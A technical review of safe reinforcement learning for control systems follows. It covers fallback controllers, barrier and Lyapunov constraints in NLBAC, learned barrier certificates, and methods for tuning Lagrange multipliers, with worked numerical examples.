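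In the experiment, the network learned to imitate a deliberately bad expert, an aggressive and noisy controller that fails from many starting states. The trained policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the system wherever the original backup did. Because this was imitation learning, the network did not have to explore for reward. In a simpler curve-fitting test, the projection kept the network's output within a limit of 1.4, while an ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 did not. The method needs no filter or takeover rule at run time, which makes it attractive but also means that no independent controller can intervene if the model is wrong.

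### Matching the fallback to the problem

The methods so far require either a working controller or a usable model, and most of the guarantees require both. When neither exists, engineers can train the fallback by constrained reinforcement learning or train a recovery policy using a safety critic. In both cases, they must then rely on testing.

| Fallback | What must exist beforehand | What is guaranteed | Conditions that favour it |
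|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that restores safety, as in training wheels | A rule that recovers from any state the policy may leave behind | Eventual recovery while the load is within capacity; the threshold may be exceeded | Live systems in which brief excursions do little harm |
| Fixed goal-reaching controller, as in CALF-Wrapper | A controller that reaches the goal from every state; a trained policy with its critic | Eventual arrival at the goal; no protection against violations | A slow but reliable controller exists and no state is forbidden |
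| Quadratic program | A control-affine model and a valid barrier function | None, because of the slack variables | Good model, simple constraints, no finished controller |
| Neural backup trained alongside the primary policy, as in RLBUS | An exact model and small certified regions | No violations in training or afterwards, from a safe start | Few state variables; unclear in advance where the task will lead |
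| Neural backup trained first and frozen, as in PS2-RL | An exact model, a certified region and a choice of states to practise on | No violations from a safe start, whatever the primary policy proposes | Good simulator, more state variables, performance near the limits matters |
| Frozen backup with a trainable correction | A linear model and a stabilising controller | Stability after every update, if the safety check covers all relevant states | Small linear systems with no room for a filter at run time |
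| Fallback learned without a model or certified region | A cost signal and enough experience of danger | None | No working controller and no reliable model |

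## Writing the objectives and constraints for the two policies

The quadratic program in the Oxford group's 2023 method needs an engineer's model of the system and works most easily when the barrier conditions are linear in the action. *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limitations by training the fallback as a second neural network. NLBAC stands for "neural ordinary differential equations-based Lyapunov-Barrier Actor-Critic", and it uses the differential equations as a learned model of the system. *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter workshop version.

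| Version | Model of the system | Barrier function | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Engineer's model, corrected by a Gaussian process | Written in advance | Quadratic program |
| 2024 | Learned differential equation | Written in advance | Trained network |
| 2025, first variant | Learned differential equation | Written in advance | Trained network |
| 2025, second variant | Learned differential equation | Learned during training | None |

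A trained fallback network can handle constraints of almost any shape, but nothing at run time tests whether its actions meet the barrier conditions. The quadratic program, by contrast, computes each action from those conditions in the current state.

### The primary policy's problem

The primary policy should earn as much reward as possible while meeting the barrier and Lyapunov conditions in every state. Let $[z]_+$ equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and let x′ be the state that follows x. The problem is then

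$$\max_{\pi_p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[V^{\pi_p}(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x}\big[-\Phi_i(x)\big]_+=0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{x}\big[L(x')-(1-\beta)L(x)\big]_+=0 .$$

Here $V^{\pi_p}$ is the value function of the primary policy, and $\Phi_i$ is the margin by which the system meets barrier condition i. In the simplest case $\Phi_i(x)=h_i(x')-(1-\eta)\,h_i(x)$, which is the inequality from the first section with all terms moved to one side. The sums run over all states in the theoretical analysis, but over a batch from the replay buffer in practice. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier and squared penalty.

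The 2024 version wrote both constraints as plain averages, although its code already set negative terms to zero. The 2025 version includes this step in the problem formulation. This makes the Lyapunov condition stricter than the theory requires. Zhao and colleagues show that the system approaches its goal if L falls on average over the states it visits, but their constraint requires L to fall in every one of them. Requiring a decrease in every state gives the policy a clear direction at each step, but it also rules out any detour during which L rises temporarily. This creates many of the conflicts that the fallback has to resolve.

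The barrier constraint also applies in states where h is already negative. With h = −5 and η = 0.1, the next state must have h of at least −4.5, so the policy has to recover a tenth of the deficit at every step. A vehicle too close to an obstacle can do this by backing away, but a car that can no longer stop in time cannot, because full braking only keeps h from falling further. No policy can bring the sum to zero for a batch that contains such a state.

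The constraints depend on where the current policy's action would lead, but a stored transition records only what happened after an old action in the same state. The algorithm therefore needs a model to predict the outcome of the current policy's action.

### Why some barriers need longer predictions

The *relative degree* of a barrier function is the number of steps before an action affects it. It is 1 for the unicycle, whose action changes its distance to an obstacle within one step. It is 2 for a car whose action sets its acceleration, because the acceleration has almost no effect on the car's position until the second step. It is 3 for a simulated quadcopter whose controller sets how quickly the thrust changes, because thrust alters the acceleration, which alters the speed, which alters the position.

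For the car, a one-step condition on distance gives the policy almost no guidance, since every action leads to practically the same next position. NLBAC therefore applies the barrier inequality twice. The first application gives the margin $h_{t+1}-(1-\eta)h_t$. The second treats this margin as a barrier function of its own, which may shrink by at most a fraction η per step. With the same η both times, the condition becomes

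$$h_{t+2}-2(1-\eta)\,h_{t+1}+(1-\eta)^2\,h_t\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Checking it takes two predicted states, and a barrier of relative degree 3 takes three. The Lyapunov condition always takes one.

With the longer condition, distance alone can work as a barrier for a car with momentum, provided that the engineer chooses η to suit the brakes and the car begins far enough away. For the car from the earlier examples, let h be the distance d to the obstacle, with steps of 0.1 s. At η = 0.1 and speed v, the condition requires a deceleration of at least 2v − d, in metres and seconds. At 20 m/s, the car can coast until it is 40 m away and must then brake, gently at first. If it never brakes harder than the condition requires, the deceleration it needs later peaks at about 7.7 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². At η = 0.05, the car must start braking 80 m away and never needs more than about 3.8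 m/s².

A condition that links three or four successive states doesn't fit the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a cost to a single transition, so Zhao and colleagues don't use that framework. Their training method needs only a number for each sampled state that measures how badly the policy would break the condition there, no matter how many predictions are used to compute that number.

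### The learned model

A neural network could predict the next state directly, but it would then work only for the time step at which someone recorded the data. NLBAC instead trains a network $F_\psi$ to output the rate at which the state changes. A numerical solver adds up these changes over one time step, during which the action u stays constant:

$$\hat x_{k+1}=\hat x_k+\int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}}F_\psi(\tau,\hat x_\tau,u_k)\,d\tau .$$

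The dynamics model is a *neural ordinary differential equation*. Training reduces the average absolute error between the predicted and recorded sequences of states. Engineers can build what they know about the system into the network. For the unicycle and the quadcopter, the network has two parts, one of which is multiplied by the action, as in the control-affine model of 2023. For a chain of five cars, the model assumes no such structure, and a single network maps the time, the five positions and five speeds, and the action to ten rates of change.

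NLBAC uses the model only for the constraints. Its critic learns from real transitions, and the model never predicts more than three steps ahead. Some other model-based methods train the critic on long imaginary trajectories, in which errors accumulate from step to step. In NLBAC, the whole chain from action to predicted state to barrier margin is differentiable, so the predictions also supply gradients that show how a small change in the action would change the margin.

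Even short predictions have to be precise. In the car-following simulation, a step lasts 0.02 s and the acceleration is at most 3 m/s². Braking fully for two steps changes the car's position by ½ × 3 × 0.04² = 0.0024 m, or 2.4 mm, compared with coasting, so an error of that size in the second predicted position is as large as the action's entire effect. The network may reach this precision in simulation, where positions are exact. On a road, sensors typically measure distance to within centimetres, so the same constraint would need longer time steps or careful filtering.

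The other cars make prediction even harder. Fixed formulas control them, although the 2024 version describes them as driven by people. The fifth car's formula adds a deceleration of 20 × 13 = 260 m/s² as soon as that car comes within 13 m of the third, far more than any road car can achieve. A smooth network can only approximate this jump. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the learned model departs from the real dynamics and that the gap may be large in more complex tasks. The 2025 version lists reducing this gap as future work and suggests using several models together.

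### When the goal and safety conflict

Infeasible states, in which the barrier and Lyapunov conditions conflict, can arise in two ways. Zhao and colleagues describe them most clearly in the 2023 version, where each of the two simulations contains one.

In the unicycle simulation, the vehicle stays safe but gets stuck behind an obstacle.

The car-following simulation produces the opposite failure. The policy controls the fourth of five cars and should keep it between 9 and 10 m behind the third, while staying at least 2.5 m from its neighbours. The fifth driver reacts to the third car and ignores the fourth. If the gap between the third and fifth cars shrinks to 11 m, the fourth must be no more than 8.5 m behind the third to stay 2.5 m ahead of the fifth. The Lyapunov condition pulls it back towards 9.5 m, too close to the fifth car. The goal itself is now unsafe, and if the policy gives the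 Lyapunov condition too much weight, it causes a collision.

Whether a state is infeasible also depends on the policy, because L adds up future distances from the goal under the primary policy. For example, suppose a vehicle is 2 m from its goal with an obstacle in between. A policy that can steer around the obstacle does so in large steps, after which the vehicle is 2.2, 2.4, 2.2, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and finally 0 m from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is 8.6 at the start and 7.1 after the first step. L falls by 17% even though the vehicle moves further from the goal, so the first step meets the Lyapunov condition with β = 0.1.

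If the policy has never found a way around the obstacle, it stays at 2 m forever, and L is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. From a position slightly to one side, the same policy drives back to the trap, so L is 20 there too. The sidestep then doesn't decrease L, which violates the condition. A policy stuck behind an obstacle therefore produces a Lyapunov function that doesn't favor leaving, so another controller has to provide the first experiences of going around.

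### The fallback's problem

When the conditions conflict, safety takes priority, so the fallback's problem drops the Lyapunov condition and keeps the barrier conditions:

$$\max_{\pi_f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;u\sim\pi_f}\big[V^{\pi_p}(x')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x\big[-\Phi^{f}_i(x)\big]_+=0\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The superscript $f$ on $\Phi^{f}_i$ means that the predicted states follow the fallback's actions. The fallback has its own multipliers and penalty weight, but its objective uses the primary policy's value function, evaluated at the state $x'$ that the fallback's action leads to. $V^{\pi_p}(x')$ is the return that the system will collect from $x'$ onwards if the primary policy is in control. The best fallback action is therefore the one that puts the primary policy in the best position one step later. Zhao and colleagues state that they intend the fallback to be used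 for a single step before switching back to the primary policy.

With this choice, the fallback takes little computation to train because it needs no critic of its own. In the implementation, the fallback's objective is the primary critic's estimate $Q^{\pi_p}(x,u)$ for its action, plus a bonus for randomness. This estimate includes the reward for the current step, so it differs slightly from the formula above when the reward depends on the action. The Lyapunov condition no longer applies, but the goal still affects training through the reward. In the unicycle simulation, the reward includes 30 points for each metre of progress and 500 for arrival.

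The published takeover rule keeps the fallback in control for longer than one step, until the vehicle has moved some distance from the trap or a time limit expires. What this does to the return follows from a standard identity. If the fallback acts for k steps from state $x_0$ and the primary policy acts from then on, the return changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{t}\,\big(Q^{\pi_p}(x_t,u_t)-V^{\pi_p}(x_t)\big)\Big].$$

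Each term compares one fallback action with the action the primary policy would have taken. If no term is negative, a long intervention does no harm. But the barrier conditions can force the fallback to take actions that are worse in terms of reward than the primary policy's. If each action loses 2 points and γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is 2 points for a one-step intervention and about 79 for a fifty-step one. The fallback's objective counts only one of these losses at a time, so it gives the fallback no incentive to keep the intervention short or to accept a larger loss now that would end it sooner.

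A one-step objective can also miss an escape that takes many steps. Suppose the primary policy can get round the obstacle only from at least 20 steps to the left or right, and earns no reward from anywhere nearer. At the trap, every state that the fallback can reach in one step has a value of zero, so the objective does not distinguish between them. An objective that allowed for 20 fallback steps in a row would give the first sidestep a value of about 409 (0.99²⁰ × 500), before adding the reward for progress. The critic is a smooth network, so in practice its estimates may rise gradually towards the escape and give the fallback some guidance.

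Otherwise the fallback relies on chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend raising soft actor-critic's setting for minimum policy randomness when training the fallback, so that varied actions free the vehicle. A vehicle that stepped left or right at random would need 400 steps on average to get 20 steps from where it started. At 0.02 s per step, this takes eight seconds, which is acceptable for a unicycle beside a stationary obstacle but could be far too slow for a car in traffic.

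The one-step assumption does not affect one-step barrier conditions, because whether an action meets one does not depend on which policy acts next. For barriers of relative degree 2 or 3, the constraint uses two or three predicted states that all follow the fallback, while the objective returns control to the primary policy after the first. For a simple car the difference is small, because the first action largely determines the position two steps later. A fallback that must stay in control for many steps would do better with its own critic, trained on the return that the two policies actually earn together.

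### What the two policies learn from

Both policies train on the same replay buffer. As in the 2023 version, the 2025 pseudocode adds a transition to the buffer only when the primary policy has acted. The 2025 text contradicts this by describing the buffer as one that "saves all data". If the pseudocode is accurate, the system never learns from the outcomes of the fallback's actions.

The fallback trains on states that the primary policy visited, paired with actions that the fallback itself proposes. The 2024 version defines the formal problem this way. The training data works reasonably well at the start of an intervention, because the takeover rule waits until the vehicle has been stuck for some time. If the vehicle was stuck for 50 steps, the buffer already has 50 samples from almost the same spot. After a few fallback steps, the vehicle may enter an area that the primary policy has never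 visited, where the critic, the learned model and the fallback all have to extrapolate.

Even at the trap, most stored actions push towards the obstacle, because that is what the primary policy does there. The buffer may hold few examples of the other actions the fallback has to evaluate, such as reversing or turning sharply. Suppose the critic gives sharp left turns a value of 50 when the true value is 10, and every other action a value of about 20. Training will move the fallback towards sharp left turns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would then turn left and collect lower rewards than predicted, which would soon bring the estimate down. Here, the buffer never receives the results of the fallback's left turns, so the error lasts until the primary policy happens to try the same action in a similar state.

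The model has the same weakness, with more serious consequences for safety. If it underestimates how far the vehicle swings out in a sharp turn, the barrier term in the fallback's objective is zero for an action that actually clips the obstacle. The collision then does not appear in the model's training data.

Two features of the method reduce the problem. Early in training, the primary policy acts almost at random, so the buffer contains a wide range of actions, though perhaps few of them near the trap. When the primary policy regains control, it starts from wherever the fallback left the vehicle, so its next transitions add data from that area to the buffer.

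Leaving out the fallback's data makes sense only for the Lyapunov network. In its basic form, this network estimates future distances under the primary policy from states alone, so transitions produced by another controller would bias the estimate. The critic can be trained on the fallback's transitions if they are stored with the action the fallback carried out, because $Q^{\pi_p}(x,u)$ covers any first action u and the Bellman update assumes that the primary policy takes over from the next state. The model can also be trained on these transitions, since a vehicle's response to an action doesn't depend on which controller chose it.

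An engineer could therefore store every transition, mark those made by the fallback, and exclude only these from the Lyapunov network's training. Zhao and colleagues mention that the Lyapunov network can also take the action as an input, which could let it train on all the data too. This change would require little extra work and would add data exactly where the fallback acts, but the published experiments do not test it.

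Anyone who keeps the original scheme should also check how the code assembles training sequences for the model. Each sequence needs consecutive states, but two neighbouring entries in the buffer may come from before and after an intervention. A sequence that spans this gap would teach the model that the vehicle jumped to a new place in a single step.

### Replacing the fallback with a learned certificate

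All of this assumes that an engineer can write down a barrier function. When nobody can, NLBAC's second variant learns one from a simple signal b, which is zero in ordinary states and a negative number D in states that violate a constraint. The *barrier certificate* of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of this signal:

$$H^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,b(x_i)\Big],\qquad x_0=x .$$

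H is an ordinary value function, so a network can learn it with the Bellman update, without expert demonstrations or labels for safe and unsafe regions. H is zero in states from which π never causes a violation and negative in all others. The set of safe states now depends on the policy. For example, a car 60 m from an obstacle is safe under a policy that brakes hard but unsafe under one that brakes late.

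Zhao and colleagues assume that a policy in an unsafe state causes a violation within some fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, H could be too close to zero for any network to distinguish it from zero. In the unicycle simulation, D is −20. If each collision ends the episode and γ = 0.99, H is −7.3 when a collision is certain to happen 100 steps ahead and −0.0009 when it is certain to happen 1,000 steps ahead.

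#### The theorem without the Lyapunov condition

Given a policy $\pi_n$, the next policy maximises $V^{\pi_n}(x')$ in every state subject to

$$H^{\pi_n}(x')\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon)\,H^{\pi_n}(x).$$

The proof uses ε ≥ 1. From a safe state, where H = 0, the new policy must move to another state that is safe under the old policy. In an unsafe state, the policy may be unable to satisfy the constraint, in which case the theory assumes that it picks the action with the highest H. The procedure amounts to policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates a policy and then improves its choice in every state. Here the improvement step puts safety first and uses reward only to choose between equally safe actions.

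Zhao and colleagues prove that the set of safe states never shrinks from one policy to the next and eventually becomes the full safe set, provided that the first policy is safe from at least one state. If the new policy's first step leads into the set where the old policy was safe, the same rule keeps every later step inside that set. Any state from which one action leads into the set also joins it, unless that state is itself a violation. The return from states in the set never falls either.

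These results require exact values of H and V and the best possible policy in every state. Gradient training satisfies neither condition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it usually finds only a locally optimal solution, with a smaller safe set.

#### The argument that no fallback is needed

The theorem covers the problem without the Lyapunov condition. Adding that condition makes infeasible states possible again, and a further proposition addresses them. It assumes that in any infeasible state, every update has a positive probability of producing a policy that satisfies the Lyapunov condition. Such a policy drives the system towards the goal and causes an immediate violation, so H is negative in the infeasible state. H is zero at the starting state if later policies are safe from there. A system that starts with H = 0 and never moves to a state with negative H therefore never enters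 an infeasible state. Because the system learns to avoid these states, Zhao and colleagues write that the fallback may be unnecessary in these circumstances.

The argument assumes that policies keep crashing in the trap. Training might instead produce a policy that drives up to the obstacle and waits there. This policy breaks the Lyapunov condition but causes no violation, so H is zero at the trap and waiting there counts as perfectly safe under the certificate. The vehicle can then get stuck exactly as before, with no fallback to free it. This outcome becomes more likely the better the safety constraint works, because the constraint penalises driving into the obstacle but not waiting.

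The proof also uses two different probabilities interchangeably. The assumption is about the chance that an update will produce a policy that drives forward, whereas H describes the policy that the update actually produced. If that policy waits, H is zero, even if the update was likely to produce one that drives forward.

Applying the assumption to random actions instead would violate the proposition's condition that the starting state be safe. A soft actor-critic policy gives every permitted action some probability, so a vehicle beside an obstacle always has some chance of hitting it. Some sequence of random actions also leads from the starting state to a collision, so H is slightly negative there.

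The claim that the starting state stays safe once it has become safe has a further gap, because it rests on the theorem, whose proof leaves out the Lyapunov condition. With the condition included, an update could push a policy from a safe route into an infeasible state and from there into a violation, making the starting state unsafe again. The set of infeasible states may also change between updates, because L changes with the policy.

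A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Early in training, policies probably crash often near obstacles that block the way to the goal, so H is strongly negative there and close to zero on open ground. The constraint then steers the policy away from the trap before the policy has learned to wait there. This may well be enough when the vehicle has another route, and the group limits its analysis to tasks that have a safe path to the goal. The argument is less convincing for the car between two others, because the other drivers create the trap and the fourth car may be unable to avoid it by taking another route. The group tested the certificate on the unicycle, the quadcopter and another simulated aircraft, but not on car-following.

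The certificate can't be learned without violations. Before the first one, every signal in the buffer is zero, so H = 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly and the constraint permits any action. One kind of violation may also reveal little about another, as when collisions with an obstacle don't show that flying too high is forbidden. Zhao and colleagues expect more violations early in training than with a well-designed barrier function, because the certificate and the policy both start from scratch. As the policy improves, violations become rare in new data. If the buffer has a limited size and discards old violations, the certificate may gradually lose the examples it used to learn what is unsafe.

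With a single policy, every transition goes into the buffer, so the gap in the fallback's data disappears. This makes the learned certificate attractive in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. On a machine that must not crash, a barrier function written in advance is the safer starting point, and a fallback is worth keeping if there is any risk of getting stuck. An engineer could use the learned certificate as the fallback's safety constraint, which would handle a policy that has learned to wait, but the group did not try this combination.

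## Setting the Lagrange multipliers

An engineer could fix the Lagrange multipliers in the two policies' objectives at the start, but fixed weights are fragile. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to navigate mazes. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller fixed reward for retreating to a safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze had a solution, but the safe square was much easier to reach than the goal.

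A reward of 0.1 for retreating drove retreats towards zero. At 0.2, the network kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. Every tested value from 0.3 upwards led to constant retreat. At 0.4, for example, the network retreated every time after a few updates and stopped solving mazes.

The right value depends on how skilled the network already is. If it solves 20% of the mazes it attempts, an attempt is worth 0.2 on average, so a retreat worth 0.4 is better. With more practice it might solve 80%, but it stops attempting mazes before it gets that practice. The gradient towards success also shrinks as the policy shifts to retreating. For a simple softmax policy over success, retreat and error, this gradient is $p_S(1-J)$, where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $J$ the expected reward. It is 0.18 when the three outcomes are equally likely, but 0.006, about thirty times smaller,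 at 98% retreat and 1% success.

In a maze where a single policy decides whether to retreat, Arora and colleagues got better results by tying the retreat reward to the current success rate than by fixing it. An objective built from the logarithms of the probabilities did better still. A fixed safety penalty has the same weakness as a fixed reward, because its effect depends on a policy that is still changing. Multiplier methods adjust the penalty during training.

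### Dual ascent

Let $g(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-d$ be the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds its limit, and define

$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\,\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,g(\pi)\big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

A policy within the limit has $g\le 0$, so its score in the brackets is at least its return. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore never below the best return of any safe policy, and the multiplier that minimises $D$ gives the tightest bound. If $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at λ, the slope of $D$ there is $-g(\pi_\lambda)$. A step downhill of size α gives

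$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,g(\pi_\lambda)\big).$$

This is *dual ascent*. (The name follows the opposite sign convention, in which the multiplier maximises.)

The fast policy from the first section has a return of 100 and a cost of 5, and the slow one has a return of 80 and a cost of 1. If the limit is changed to 2, the two policies still tie at λ = 5. With α = 1 and ties going to the slow policy, the multiplier runs through 0, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 6, 5, 4, 7 and so on. Once this cycle starts repeating, the fast policy is used once in every four rounds, so the average cost is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, exactly the limit. But when training stops, the engineer is left with only one of the policies, and the fast one has a cost more than twice the limit. A smaller α narrows the swings in λ, but the policy still switches.

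Neural policies change gradually, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the oscillation to the resulting delay. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls for too long, and violations return.

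### The augmented Lagrangian in NLBAC

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty, so the constraint contributes $\lambda g+\tfrac{\mu}{2}g^2$ to the loss. The derivative of this expression is $(\lambda+\mu g)\nabla g$, which means that the constraint acts as if its multiplier were $\lambda+\mu g$. The method adopts that value as the next multiplier:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \lambda+\mu\,g .$$

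The penalty weight μ thus doubles as the step size.

A small example is minimising $x^2$ subject to $x\ge 1$, so that $g=1-x$. The solution is x = 1, with a multiplier of 2. Starting from λ = 0 with μ = 2, successive rounds give x = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while λ becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each round halves the remaining error. With the same μ, a squared penalty without a multiplier would stay at x = 0.5, and even μ = 18 would only bring it to 0.9. Using a multiplier lets the method satisfy the constraint exactly with a moderate penalty weight.

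Zhao and colleagues use this method for both policies in NLBAC. Let $G_i=\sum_x[-\Phi_i(x)]_+$ be the total violation of barrier condition i over a batch, and $G_L$ the corresponding total for the Lyapunov condition. The primary policy minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_p}\big]+\sum_i\Big(\lambda_i G_i+\frac{\mu}{2}G_i^2\Big)+\zeta\,G_L+\frac{\mu}{2}G_L^2,$$

and the updates are

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\mu G_i,\qquad \zeta\leftarrow\zeta+\mu G_L,\qquad \mu\leftarrow s\,\mu\quad\text{with } s>1 .$$

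The fallback's loss has the same form but omits the Lyapunov terms, and its penalty weight is $\mu_f$. The car-following task has two barrier conditions, so the primary policy has three multipliers and the fallback has two.

Zhao and colleagues present the lack of a learning rate as an advantage over their 2023 method because it leaves one fewer setting to tune, but the engineer still has to choose the starting value of μ and the growth factor s. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation experiments, the augmented Lagrangian performed better than dual ascent on these state-wise constraints. Zhang and colleagues had more mixed results when they added a squared penalty to a soft actor-critic method with a single multiplier. Training oscillated less, but the final return was often lower.

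### When the penalty weight grows too large

In NLBAC's pseudocode, μ grows at every training step and has no upper limit. With a growth factor of s = 1.0001 and a starting value of 1, it doubles about every 7,000 steps and reaches 22,000 after 100,000 steps. The fallback's weight, $\mu_f$, grows only when the fallback is updated. If it is updated every tenth step, $\mu_f$ reaches 2.7 over the same period. The fallback, which is responsible for safety, then has a much weaker safety penalty than the main policy unless the engineer gives it a larger growth factor.

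A large weight also makes the problem numerically stiff. In the $x^2$ example, the loss has a curvature of 2 + μ, and gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/(2 + μ). At a learning rate of 0.0003, it diverges once μ passes about 6,700. Optimisers such as Adam may avoid divergence because they rescale the gradient, but the reward's share of each update becomes tiny. The policy then reacts to small errors in the predicted barrier values and learns little about the task.

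Zhang and colleagues raise their penalty weight by 1% at a time, only while the average violation exceeds 1/μ, and cap it at 5. This seems a better default than raising the weight at every step.

NLBAC sums violations over the batch, so doubling the batch size doubles $G_i$ and quadruples the squared penalty. Averaging the violations would avoid this dependence on batch size.

The primary policy also applies the same μ to the barrier and Lyapunov conditions, whose units differ. For the vehicle stuck 2 m from its goal, L was 20, and the Lyapunov condition with β = 0.1 required it to fall to 18, so staying put violates the condition by 2. If a step towards the obstacle violates the barrier condition by 0.1, the squared penalty for staying put is 400 times as large as the one for the unsafe step. The multipliers may correct this imbalance later, but it is simpler to rescale the conditions before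 training so that serious violations of each are similar in size.

### Multipliers that can only rise

NLBAC replaces negative constraint values with zero before updating the multipliers, so it cannot lower a multiplier the way ordinary dual ascent does. The table shows both rules with a step size of 1, starting from λ = 0.

| Constraint value | Multiplier, signed values | Multiplier, clipped values |
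|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |

Under the signed rule, the last value would lower the multiplier to −0.2, so the rule sets it to zero. The clipped multiplier never falls below 0.7, however safe the policy becomes, and every later violation raises it.

This would do no harm if the optimisation were exact. In the $x^2$ example, any multiplier of 2 or more on the clipped constraint still gives x = 1, because the penalty disappears as soon as x reaches 1. A multiplier of 4 on the signed constraint, with no squared term, would instead give x = 2.

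Training is less exact because soft actor-critic varies its actions at random and the learned model has errors, so a policy near the boundary will sometimes appear to cross it. Suppose random actions shift a car's stopping point by up to 2 m either way. A moderate multiplier allows an occasional small violation, but as the multiplier rises, the car's average stopping point moves towards 2 m short of the line. That margin may be useful in front of a wall, but in a narrow passage it could make the policy avoid a route that it could take safely.

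Clipping causes the most trouble when a batch contains states in which no action satisfies the constraint, because the multiplier then rises at every update. The same multiplier applies to all states, so a few such states make the policy more cautious everywhere.

Returning to signed values would let the multiplier fall, but a large margin in one state could again offset a violation in another. Subtracting a small tolerance from the clipped violation at each update avoids both problems. With a tolerance of 0.1, the multipliers in the table become 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. However, the engineer must accept a small amount of violation.

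### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed oscillation in 2020, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, by treating the multiplier as a control signal. A PID controller, the standard device for jobs such as holding an oven at a set temperature, combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. With $e_k=J_{C,k}-d$ as the excess cost at update k, the multiplier is

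$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,\big[J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1}\big]_+\Big]_+ .$$

The integral term is ordinary dual ascent. The proportional term responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit, and the derivative term increases the multiplier while the cost is rising.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 35 to 31, 27 and 24. With $K_I$ = 0.1, dual ascent gives multipliers of 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7, so the multiplier is still near its peak when the cost is below the limit. Adding a proportional term with $K_P$ = 0.1 gives 2.0, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.6, so the penalty starts higher and begins to fall sooner. The augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect because its effective multiplier, λ + μg, also combines past violations with the current one.

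PID control adds settings to tune, and the published evidence for it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that it often fails to beat plain dual ascent, and in their own tests it gained some stability but often lost return. Results are more favorable on HASARD, a benchmark of simulated first-person tasks in which the policy sees only camera images. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists HASARD results for 18 combinations of task and difficulty. The PID version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, had a higher mean reward than the dual-ascent version in all 18. It met the cost limit in nine, compared with three for dual ascent, and never exceeded it by more than 5%. The gains probably depend on how well the three coefficients are tuned for the task.

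### Recomputing the multiplier from every batch

Yu and colleagues observe that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier's exact best response is its maximum value if the policy's cost is above the limit and zero if the cost is just below it. Dual ascent avoids jumping between these values by taking small steps, but the multiplier then lags behind the policy. Structural Dual Adaptation makes the best response smooth, so the algorithm can recompute the multiplier in full after each batch.

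For M recent trajectories with returns $R_i$, costs $C_i$ and average cost $\bar c$, the new multiplier minimises

$$\tau\log\Big[\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{(R_i-\lambda C_i)/\tau}\Big]+\lambda\,(d-\bar c)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}\qquad\text{over } 0\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}.$$

Setting the slope to zero shows what the formula does:

$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(\bar c+m(\lambda)-d\big).$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the costs, weighted towards trajectories with a high penalised return $R-\lambda C$. The multiplier has no learning rate because a search finds it. The search narrows the interval 15 times, which gives the solution to within about 0.02 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10.

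When all trajectories have the same cost c, both averages equal c and the multiplier is β(2c − d). With d = 25 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5, so the method starts to penalise cost at half the limit. The multiplier then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit.

On OmniSafe's simulated walking robots, with a cost limit of 25, Yu and colleagues logged the multiplier throughout training.

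| Robot | Method | Mean change in multiplier per update | Updates above the limit | Mean overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Dual ascent | 0.0075 | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant | Structural Dual Adaptation | 0.0865 | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d | Dual ascent | 0.0115 | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d | Structural Dual Adaptation | 0.1154 | 13.0% | 1.41 |

The multiplier moved ten times as much under the new method, yet violations were rarer and smaller. A steady multiplier is therefore not a goal in itself, since it may be steady only because dual ascent reacts too slowly. Rewards were nearly the same on Ant and slightly higher on Walker2d, and the method added about 1.5% to computing time on Ant.

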